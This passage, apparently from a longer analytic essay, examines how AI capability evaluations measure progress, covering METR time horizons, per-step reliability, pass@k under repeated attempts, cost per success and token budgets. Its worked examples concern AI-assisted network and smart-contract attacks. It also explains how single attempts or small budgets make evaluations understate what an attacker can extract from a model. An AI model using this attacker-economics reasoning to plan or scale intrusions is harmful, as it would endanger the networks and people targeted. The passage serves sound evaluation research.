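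The curve is shallow partly because of the fitting method. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the fitted logistic curve. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better.

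METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of its estimates, estimated that horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of one hour, GPT-5 of about three and a half hours and Claude Opus 4.5 of 5.3 hours (95% interval 2.8 to 12 hours). By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

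METR then built a harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a horizon of about one human work week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

METR measured that growth on tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can check whether a network attack succeeded, but planning one may involve judgment that METR's main tasks don't measure.

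### What the critics dispute

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

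These human times are especially weak for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that METR rated at eight hours or more, people had completed only 5 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates from the data how a task's difficulty for AI models rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Within the flat range, a slight improvement could look like a tenfold leap, so time horizons can create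 apparent jumps just as exam scores can. The paper does not challenge the finding of exponential growth.

Forecasts depend heavily on which curve is fitted to past results. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis from early 2026, fitted four curves to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth, and growth that eventually levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The average forecast for reaching a 50% horizon of one month was September 2028 under steady growth and November 2027 under one of the accelerating curves, while the levelling curve almost never reached it. For a horizon of 125 years, the steady curve gave July 2032 and the accelerating curve gave December 2029.

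METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* argues for an exponential curve because it fits the years from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because no slowdown has appeared that would justify a levelling curve. The November result is consistent with steady growth at the recent pace. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in late 2025, a doubling time of 4.3 months gives 37 hours a year later, or about a work week. But this doesn't settle the matter, because it is one result on a new set of tasks and mild acceleration would look much the same over a single year.

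Small differences in the assumed pace still matter a great deal to anyone preparing for a particular level of ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts one such underestimate. The forecast combined the older, slower trend with the faster recent one, and put the most likely time horizon for the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only two and a half months after the model used as the forecast's starting point.

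The 80% horizon, which matters more than the 50% one for an attacker who can't risk failing, is disputed separately. The analysis of the four trajectories argues that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones pull the average down. METR's staff replied that they fit their curve to all the tasks of each length, so this variation already flattens it. The analysis had first claimed that METR's method measures only tasks of typical difficulty, but its author conceded that this was wrong. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. Competent analysts working from much the same data therefore differ by a factor of about twenty, which makes the 80% horizon too uncertain to serve as a precise threshold for danger.

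### Where the chain model breaks down

The formula q^L assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that no error can be repaired. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent even for tokens. If a model that gets one digit right is more likely to get the next one right, exact answers will be more common than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, the success rate is q. If a model gets 90% of digits correct, its success rate on five-digit answers could be anywhere from 59% to 90%, depending on how strongly the correct digits cluster.

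Unequal steps cause the opposite error. Suppose that 31 steps of an attack each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time. The average reliability is 97%, and putting that average into the formula gives a 39% chance of completing the attack. The real chance is under 10%. When steps are independent, using their average reliability always overstates the chance of success unless all the steps are equally hard. In this example, the graph of full completion closely follows the graph for the hard step, and improving the other 31 steps would barely change it.

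Recovery from errors can affect the result more than reliability on each step does. If a model fails 5% of steps and can't repair its errors, it completes all 32 steps of a task 19% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its errors, it succeeds 44% of the time, and if it repairs nine in ten, 85%. A model that has only become better at checking its own work could therefore show a steep rise in completed attacks without improving its first try at each step. A tester who measured only first tries would not be able to predict that rise.

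A step that the model cannot do has the most abrupt effect, because it makes the chance of completing the whole task zero, however reliable the model is on the other steps. Some of METR's results suggest that such steps are common. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate therefore describes the whole group of tasks better than most of the individual ones. On a task that the model always fails, its reliability on the other steps may improve for years without a single full success.

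If a new model can do the missing step, the score jumps to a level that depends on how reliably the model does every step. With 31 steps at 99% and one that goes from impossible to 99%, full completion rises from zero to 72%. Counting completed steps gives testers little warning of this jump, because every earlier attempt stops at or before the missing step. Testers can learn more by starting the model just past that step to measure how well it does the later ones. If it usually finishes from there, the missing step is the only thing keeping its score at zero.

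## How repeated attempts turn a low success rate into a high one

A model that completes a task in 1% of its attempts will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Most of the success rates given so far are for single attempts, but an attacker can often run a model again after it fails. What the attacker can do therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on p, the success rate for a single attempt.

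### The chance of at least one success

Language models choose each token partly at random, so a model that gets the same task twice usually makes two different attempts. Suppose that every attempt starts afresh, with no memory of the others, and succeeds with the same probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds, or pass@k, is therefore

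pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| p | 1 attempt | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 9.5% | 26% | 63% |

When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, the chance that all k independent attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−pk), which falls to 5% when pk is about 3. So it takes about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which is 300 attempts if p is 1% and 3,000 if it is 0.1%. With 1/p attempts, the average number of successes is one, but there is about a 37% chance of getting none.

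Repeated attempts can make the 32-step attack from the last section likely to succeed. A model that is 80% reliable on each step completes the attack in 0.08% of attempts, so it needs about 3,800 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. A model that is 90% reliable on each step needs only 86.

These figures assume that someone can recognise the successful attempt and tolerate the failures. They also assume that p stays the same across attempts, but a model that sees why it failed may do better on the next one. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, exclude such cases from their method for that reason. They also point out that repeated attempts raise the chance that a model's safeguards will fail.

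### What 100 attempts do to the tenfold series

In the invented series of models whose odds of success rise tenfold with each generation, 100 attempts change the success rates as follows.

| Generation | 1 attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 9% | 99.99% |
| 6 | 50% | over 99.99% |

With one attempt, success climbs from about a tenth to a half between the fifth and sixth generations. With 100 attempts, a similar climb happens between the third and fourth. When successes are rare, k attempts have very nearly k times the chance of one attempt, so

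log₁₀ pass@k ≈ log₁₀ p + log₁₀ k

Each early generation multiplies the success rate of a single attempt by 10, so making 100 attempts raises the chance of at least one success as much as two generations of improvement would, and making 1,000 raises it as much as three. If the odds only tripled with each generation, 100 attempts would match about four generations. Retrying therefore matches more generations of improvement when models improve slowly.

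Repeated attempts also make the rise steeper. With one attempt, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold gain in the odds, or 1.9 generations. With 100 attempts, it takes a 22-fold gain in the success rate per attempt (p), or 1.3 generations. For long chains of steps, the failure rate per step likewise had to fall about 22-fold. The factor is the same because repeated attempts fail only if every attempt fails, just as a chain succeeds only if every step succeeds.

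Most of the extra steepness comes from the first few retries. The required gain in odds is 40-fold with two attempts, 24-fold with ten and 22-fold with 100, and it hardly falls any further. After the first few retries, more attempts mainly make the rise happen earlier.

### Repeated attempts in practice

AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, was still improving at a million attempts per problem. In the later paper *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts helped models that were weak even then. They gave a range of models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in several sets of mathematics and programming tasks, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

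The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt per problem and 57% with 10,000.

Brown and colleagues estimated pass@k from recorded attempts with a standard formula. Given n attempts, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one success. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's ranges in 3 of 10 attempts. Those ten attempts make 45 possible pairs, and 21 of the pairs contain no success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. If none of the recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is zero for every k.

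These gains are large, but far smaller than the pass@k formula would predict if the model had the same chance of solving every problem. With a 0.27% chance per attempt on each problem, Pythia-160M would have solved 95% of them in about 1,100 attempts, but it solved only 57% in 10,000.

Much stronger models fall short in the same way. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the results of earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of the chains in an average attempt and 83.9% in at least one of eight attempts. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing work, reports a similar gain for the same model. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 32 times.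 The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Success in one | Success in at least one | Expected if every task had the same p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software faults | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Competitive programming | Gemma-2B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | about 86% |
| Competition mathematics | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | over 99.9% |
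| Chains of coding requests | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 66.7% | 83.9% | over 99.9% |
| Financial auditing | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| FrontierMath | GPT-5 | 32 | 29% | 46% | over 99.9% |

The last column is too high because it applies an average p to tasks that vary in difficulty. Suppose a model's average p is 10%. If every task has a p of 10%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds on 65% of tasks. If half the tasks have a p of 20% and the rest have a p of zero, that figure falls to 45%. If the model always completes a tenth of the tasks and never completes the others, it stays at 10% however many attempts the model makes.

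The auditing results show how much success rates can vary between real tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight runs on 44% of the tasks, failed all eight on 13%, and had mixed results on the other 43%. If its chance of passing each run had been 69% on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 5% of them.

Two models with similar scores on single attempts can differ widely after several. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% of chains in one attempt and GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, completed 51.1%. With eight attempts, GPT-6 Astra reached 63.9% and GLM-5.3-Flash reached 77.5%. If attacks behave similarly, comparing models on single attempts would understate what an open-weight model can do for someone who can keep trying.

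### Why the average failure rate falls slowly

Suppose that a model's p varies evenly across a set of tasks, with as many tasks between 0 and 10% as between 50% and 60%. To find the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts, we average (1 − p)^k over all values of p:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

Half of the tasks remain unsolved after one attempt, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after 99, so cutting the number of failures tenfold takes about ten times as many attempts. If every task had a one-half chance of being solved on each attempt, only about one task in a thousand would remain unsolved after ten attempts.

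Progress slows down because the model tends to solve the easy tasks first. After k attempts, it has solved nearly all the tasks whose success rate per attempt, p, is well above 1/k and hardly any of those whose p is well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with a p below 1/k. When p is evenly spread between 0 and 1, that share is 1/k, which is close to the exact value of 1/(k + 1).

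*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) points out that each failure is also evidence that the task is hard. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the model has a 1/2 chance of succeeding on its first attempt at a randomly chosen task. If it has already failed that task ten times, its chance on the next attempt is only 1/12. The task's p has not changed, but we have learned that it is probably low.

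Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version of this result. Suppose that, near zero, the density of tasks with success rate p is approximately C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Then for large k,

−ln(average pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which is a constant for any given b. Once few failures remain, the left side is nearly equal to the average failure rate. That average therefore falls as a power of k, even though the failure rate on each task falls exponentially. In the evenly spread case, b and C are both 1, which gives 1/k. The theorem also holds in reverse under mild conditions, so if the average follows a power law, the density of p near zero must have this form. Tasks the model finds easy or moderately hard make no difference in the long run.

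They tested this on two sets of records. One, from Brown and colleagues, covered the Pythia models' attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems. The other covered the responses of several companies' models to 159 harmful requests. In both, the failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average failure rate generally fell as a power law. Llama 3 8B was the exception, as its average fell faster than any power law on the harmful requests. The theorem accounts for this because none of the model's success rates was close to zero.

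The exponent b determines how quickly failures decline as attempts increase. Meir and colleagues measured 0.34 for a small Llama model on programming problems, and Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, obtained values around 0.35 by fitting curves to Brown and colleagues' results. With an exponent of 0.34, halving the failures takes nearly eight times as many attempts, and cutting them tenfold takes almost 900 times as many. Meir and colleagues also show that when b is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite, because the hardest tasks need so many attempts that they dominate the average.

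Results from a different model give a similar exponent. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that the model Qwen2.5-32B had failed 128 times in a row. Doubling the number of attempts to 256 per problem solved 19% of them, which corresponds to a b of about 0.3.

In the tenfold series, 100 attempts are worth two generations. Brown and colleagues also found a similar pattern in real models. When they plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family traced S-curves with about the same slope but different horizontal positions. Within a family, using a better model therefore had much the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor.

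With repeated attempts, the average success rate on a benchmark rises much more gradually than the success rate on a single task. If a model has a small but nonzero chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once goes from 10% to 90% as the number of attempts grows about 22-fold. A benchmark average can take thousands of times as many attempts to cover the same range, because some tasks need far more attempts than others. A slowly rising average is therefore poor evidence about how suddenly a model will become able to do one particular task, such as breaking into a given network.

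### Attempts that fail together

The formula for pass@k also assumes that attempts are independent. *UpSkill* (2026) warns that the same prompt can produce strongly correlated attempts, and proposes a rough correction. If the correlation between the results of any two attempts is ρ, then k attempts are worth only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, this number never exceeds ten, however many attempts someone makes.

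That would be a severe limit, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the correction gives the number of independent attempts that would measure average accuracy as well as the actual attempts do, not the exact chance of at least one success. Survey statisticians devised it for samples that include several people from the same household, whose answers tend to be alike.

The correction can be misleading, as the case where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 shows. Two attempts at the same randomly chosen task then have a correlation of one third, because an easy task is easy both times. The correction would therefore count any number of attempts as at most three independent ones, which would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time at the average p of one half. But the true success rate after k attempts is k/(k + 1), which reaches 99% at 99 attempts and continues to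 rise.

Attempts at one task may also be correlated for reasons besides its difficulty, but this is harder to test. Levi showed that a model with correlated attempts fits Brown and colleagues' curves about as well as one with uneven difficulty, so the curves don't show which is right. Bay and Yearick used records of a small Llama model's 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems in each of five sessions. Each problem's success rate barely changed between sessions. The extra correlation was about 0.0007, compared with about 0.4 from differences in difficulty. Uneven difficulty therefore explains nearly all of the correlation between attempts in plain repeated sampling, at least for this model.

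The formula still applies when repeated attempts look alike, as they often do, because a model that makes the same mistake nearly every time has a low p on that task. *LEAF* (2026) gives examples from tests in which general-purpose models controlled robots. On two tasks, the models repeated the choice that had made them fail in 10 of 11 and 15 of 17 retries, usually changing only details such as speed. If every retry that avoided the bad choice succeeded, p would be around 10%, and about 30 attempts would be enough. On another task, the models had to remove a transparent lid, and all 36 attempts failed because none of them did.

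New models that received an explanation of the hidden cause succeeded in 75% to 100% of runs on the tasks studied, so the physical movements were not the obstacle. The explanation helped more than dozens of retries did. Labiad and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. They trained a small model to suggest ideas for each problem and had Qwen2.5-32B divide its 128 attempts among those ideas. It then solved 39% of the problems it had previously failed to solve, about twice as many as with 128 ordinary attempts.

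Attempts depend on each other when something outside the model affects them all. If a test computer is faulty, or a network's owner has already fixed the weakness an attack relies on, every attempt fails for the same reason. Suppose the task is possible with probability r and, if it is possible, each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is then r × [1 − (1 − p)^k], which cannot exceed r. Someone who sees only failures may not be able to tell whether the task is impossible or the attempts were unlucky.

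### Tasks that no number of attempts will solve

If p is zero, then (1 − p)^k is 1 for every k, and further attempts don't help. When a share q of a set of tasks is impossible for a model, its average success rate can't exceed 1 − q, however many attempts it makes. For example, if a fifth of the tasks are impossible and the model has a p of 10% on the rest, it solves 52% of all the tasks within ten attempts and just under the limit of 80% within 100. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the general rule that if p is above zero on a fixed task, the chance of failing every attempt tends to zero as independent attempts accumulate. Any average failure rate that persists must therefore come from tasks that the model cannot solve.

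Tasks that a model would never solve, however many times it tried, may be rare in theory. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives some probability to every possible text would eventually solve everything. But the chance of success on each attempt, p, can be so small that this makes no practical difference, as with the third generation under the Gompertz curve. Developers and testers also often use settings that stop a model from choosing very unlikely tokens, which can reduce p to zero. And retrying can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know and can't look up or work out.

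The Pythia models may have run into a limit of this kind. The 160-million-parameter version solved more than half of the mathematics problems when given 10,000 attempts at each, but all eight Pythia models failed every attempt at the competitive programming problems. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. Llama-3-70B-Instruct also seemed to reach a limit on just one of 128 school mathematics problems, which it failed in all 10,000 attempts, but the official answer to that problem turned out to be wrong.

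Labiad and colleagues collected problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row, and ordinary retries then solved almost a fifth of them, so even 128 failures do not show that p is zero. With smaller samples, the error can be much larger. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), some types of programming task had a success rate of zero in three to five attempts, but rates of 5% to 38% in a larger test. The paper warns against announcing an emergent ability just because such a score rises above zero, since the earlier zero may have been bad luck.

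*Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) reports that a method of generating answers without random choices solved 10% to 29% of the mathematics problems that six ordinary attempts had missed, using the same amount of compute. The paper concludes that the model had been close to solving them and needed a different kind of variety. That may be right, but six more ordinary attempts would also have solved some of these problems, so the change of method doesn't account for all of the gain.

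Epoch AI's FrontierMath results are better evidence of a real limit to what repeated attempts can achieve. Under a pure power law, each doubling of attempts eventually removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. For GPT-5, the first doubling removed about 8% of them and the fifth only 2.5%, as one would expect if its chance of success per attempt were zero or nearly zero on a large share of the problems. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50% of the problems, however many attempts it made.

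To check this, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. Epoch AI acknowledges that this test can't distinguish a success rate of zero from a small one. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, its success rate is 1/1,024 per attempt, and it needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. If all ten problems had been like that, there would still have been a 38% chance that all 1,000 attempts failed.

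GPT-5's successors went beyond whatever limit it had reached. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 48 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved four that no earlier model had solved in any run, which raised the total ever solved from 13 to 17. Epoch AI's later *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts the total at 20. A p of zero applies to one model on one task, with particular tools and instructions, and a new model can have a higher p on the same task.

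When a model gains an ability that its predecessor lacked entirely, repeated attempts make the change look larger. Suppose a model cannot do one step of a 32-step attack, and its successor is 90% reliable on every step. The successor succeeds in only 3.4% of single attempts, but it has a 97% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The earlier model always fails, so the chance of success in 100 attempts jumps from zero to 97%. Repeated attempts would have revealed a small but growing success rate several generations earlier, but they give no early warning of an ability that is missing altogether.

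## What attempts cost, and when more of them stop helping

Someone who can keep retrying will eventually get a success even from a model that works once in 10,000 attempts, but every attempt costs money. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so

cost per success = c / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes this measure for language models in general. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies it to cyber-attacks, dividing the total cost of all runs in a test by the number that succeeded.

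Suppose an attempt costs $1. At a success rate of 0.01%, each success costs $10,000 on average, and at 1% it costs $100. Success is a hundred times cheaper at the higher rate, but both rates look close to zero. In a test of 100 attempts, a model with the lower rate will almost certainly never succeed, and one with the higher rate will succeed at most once about 74% of the time.

In the tenfold series of models, the cost falls as follows.

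| Generation | p | Cost per success at $1 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | $100,001 |
| 2 | 0.01% | $10,001 |
| 3 | 0.1% | $1,001 |
| 4 | 1% | $101 |
| 5 | 9% | $11 |
| 6 | 50% | $2 |
| 7 | 91% | $1.10 |

Between the fifth and seventh generations, success goes from unusual to routine, but the attacker saves only about $10. The first three improvements save $99,900, though they are barely visible on a linear graph of p. For an attacker with a fixed budget who can retry freely, the important change therefore comes well before the model looks reliable.

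Irregular reports measured costs for two challenges. On one, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On the other, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that a task should count as practically solved when the cost is this manageable. That is reasonable if the attacker can fail 20 or 60 times without consequences, but not every attacker can.

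The successful runs cost far less, $2.87 and $7.15 on average, because a model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the limit. Quoting only those prices would be misleading. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search for flaws in an operating system that took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but they note that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

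An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. Xiao, Killian and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 2,849 smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, once each in a simulation. It found two that it could steal from, a success rate of 0.07%. At $1.22 per run, each find cost $1,738 and brought in $1,847 on average, so even this low success rate was enough to break even, with a profit of $109 per find. But with only two finds, a 95% interval for the long-run cost per find is roughly $500 to $14,000, so the profit could easily have been a loss.

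Retrying the same task becomes less worthwhile with each failure. If the chance of success per attempt is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the next attempt after k failures has a 1/(k + 2) chance of success. Someone who pays $1 per attempt for a success worth $100 gains nothing on average by continuing after 98 failures, when the next attempt has a 1% chance of success and an expected value of $1. Erol and colleagues found that common ways of using more compute to produce answers typically raised the cost per correct solution.

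### Longer attempts

An attacker can also let each attempt run longer instead of making more attempts. Testers limit an attempt with a token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write before they stop it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports a joint study with Irregular on the effect of raising this limit. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of an attempt so the model could continue after the record grew too long to read at once.

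In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models benefited more than older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. An attempt under the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

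AISI illustrates the danger with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Testing with too small a budget could wrongly place a model below a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards apply. A 25-fold increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so the success rate in this example rises by an average of roughly 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

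The longer attempts succeed six times as often but use 25 times as many tokens. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens on average with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. We can work out which budget is cheapest. Let t be the budget, t₀ the budget at which successes begin and g the gain per doubling, so that

p = g · log₂(t / t₀)

The number of tokens used per success is then t/p, which is lowest when t is e times t₀, or about 2.7 times the smallest number of tokens that works. In AISI's example, that is about 3 million tokens, where the success rate is only 8%.

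AISI and Irregular found a dip of this kind on difficult challenges, where the cost per success fell as the budget grew and then rose again. A model with a very small budget hardly ever finishes, while much of the extra money in a very large budget goes to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem at all. AISI suggests using the dip to choose a test budget. This would give a good estimate of what the cheapest attack costs, but it could miss tasks that a model completes only at much greater expense.

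An attacker's choice between many short attempts and one long one should depend on why the short ones fail. In AISI's example, 25 attempts of 2 million tokens each use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million. If each short attempt has a 5% chance of solving any given task, at least one of the 25 succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But if the model always solves one task in twenty within 2 million tokens and never solves the others, 25 short attempts still solve only 5% of the tasks.

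McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, dividing the tokens raised success from 42% to 61%. On two sets of software tasks and on FrontierMath, it added only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was close to the largest they tried. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, although that comparison used only 12 problems. Tasks in which each step builds on earlier ones, such as a multi-step attack on a network, seem to need some long attempts.

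### How the budget changes the measured speed of progress

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how many tokens models needed for 289 software and cyber tasks with how long the tasks take a skilled person. Token use rose with human time along a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person 60 times as long would need about 18 to 60 times as many tokens. AISI's rounded examples rise faster, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task, so the exact rate is uncertain. But longer tasks clearly need more tokens, and no model completed an AISI cyber range that takes an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

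A tester who always stops at 2.5 million tokens would record zero on such a range for every model, however much the models improved. If the tester then raised the limit, the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

AISI had used that 2.5-million limit to estimate that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend for models released over the past year became about 60% steeper. The Decoder reports that this trend's doubling time was 67 to 91 days with the smaller limit and 40 to 50 days with the larger one.

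The small-budget trend describes what someone gets from a cheap attempt, and the large-budget trend describes what a well-funded attacker can do, so neither is the single correct measure of how fast models are improving. Comparing an old model's small-budget score with a new model's large-budget score would exaggerate the improvement.

METR (2026), in a note on measures of ability, doubts that new models are just cheaper versions of old ones, because new models seem to reach some scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. McFadyen and colleagues found evidence that supports this doubt. They attributed most of the improvement between generations to solving new tasks and solving the same tasks more often, and the rest to solving the same tasks with fewer tokens.

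Newer models also needed fewer tokens for cyber tasks. Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful theft from a smart contract fell by 70% over four generations of Anthropic's models, so the same spending would buy about 3.4 times as many successes. But AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

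### Tasks on which longer attempts help less

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how much models gained from a budget larger than each benchmark's usual one. The figures after the ± signs measure how much the gain varied.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
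| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

McFadyen and colleagues found small gains on the two software benchmarks because they started from the upper end of the usual budgets, where most of the improvement had already happened. AISI reports that larger budgets raised performance on the same benchmarks by about 25%, but it counted the rise from 1 million to 10 million tokens. TerminalBench scores were still rising slowly at 10 million tokens.

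HealthBench is a clearer exception, since all six models stopped improving within its usual small budget. AISI suggests that longer attempts help most when a model can check its work, for instance by running a program, and less when feedback is missing, late or unreliable. An experiment by McFadyen and colleagues partly supports this. They let models submit several answers, which on Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points if the models learned whether each answer was right but only 9 if they did not. This feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, though less, and made no clear difference on the other three benchmarks.

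Even within computer security, attack and defence may respond differently to extra spending. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave an open-weight model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, a set of attack challenges. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76% to 86%, although each additional solution cost about four and a half times the average for the earlier ones. When the model had to investigate past break-ins, doubling the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. It still had plenty of room to improve, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 94% with the $2.10 limit. These results cover one model on two benchmarks, so they are weak evidence that attackers generally gain more from spending than defenders do.

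### When an attacker can use many attempts

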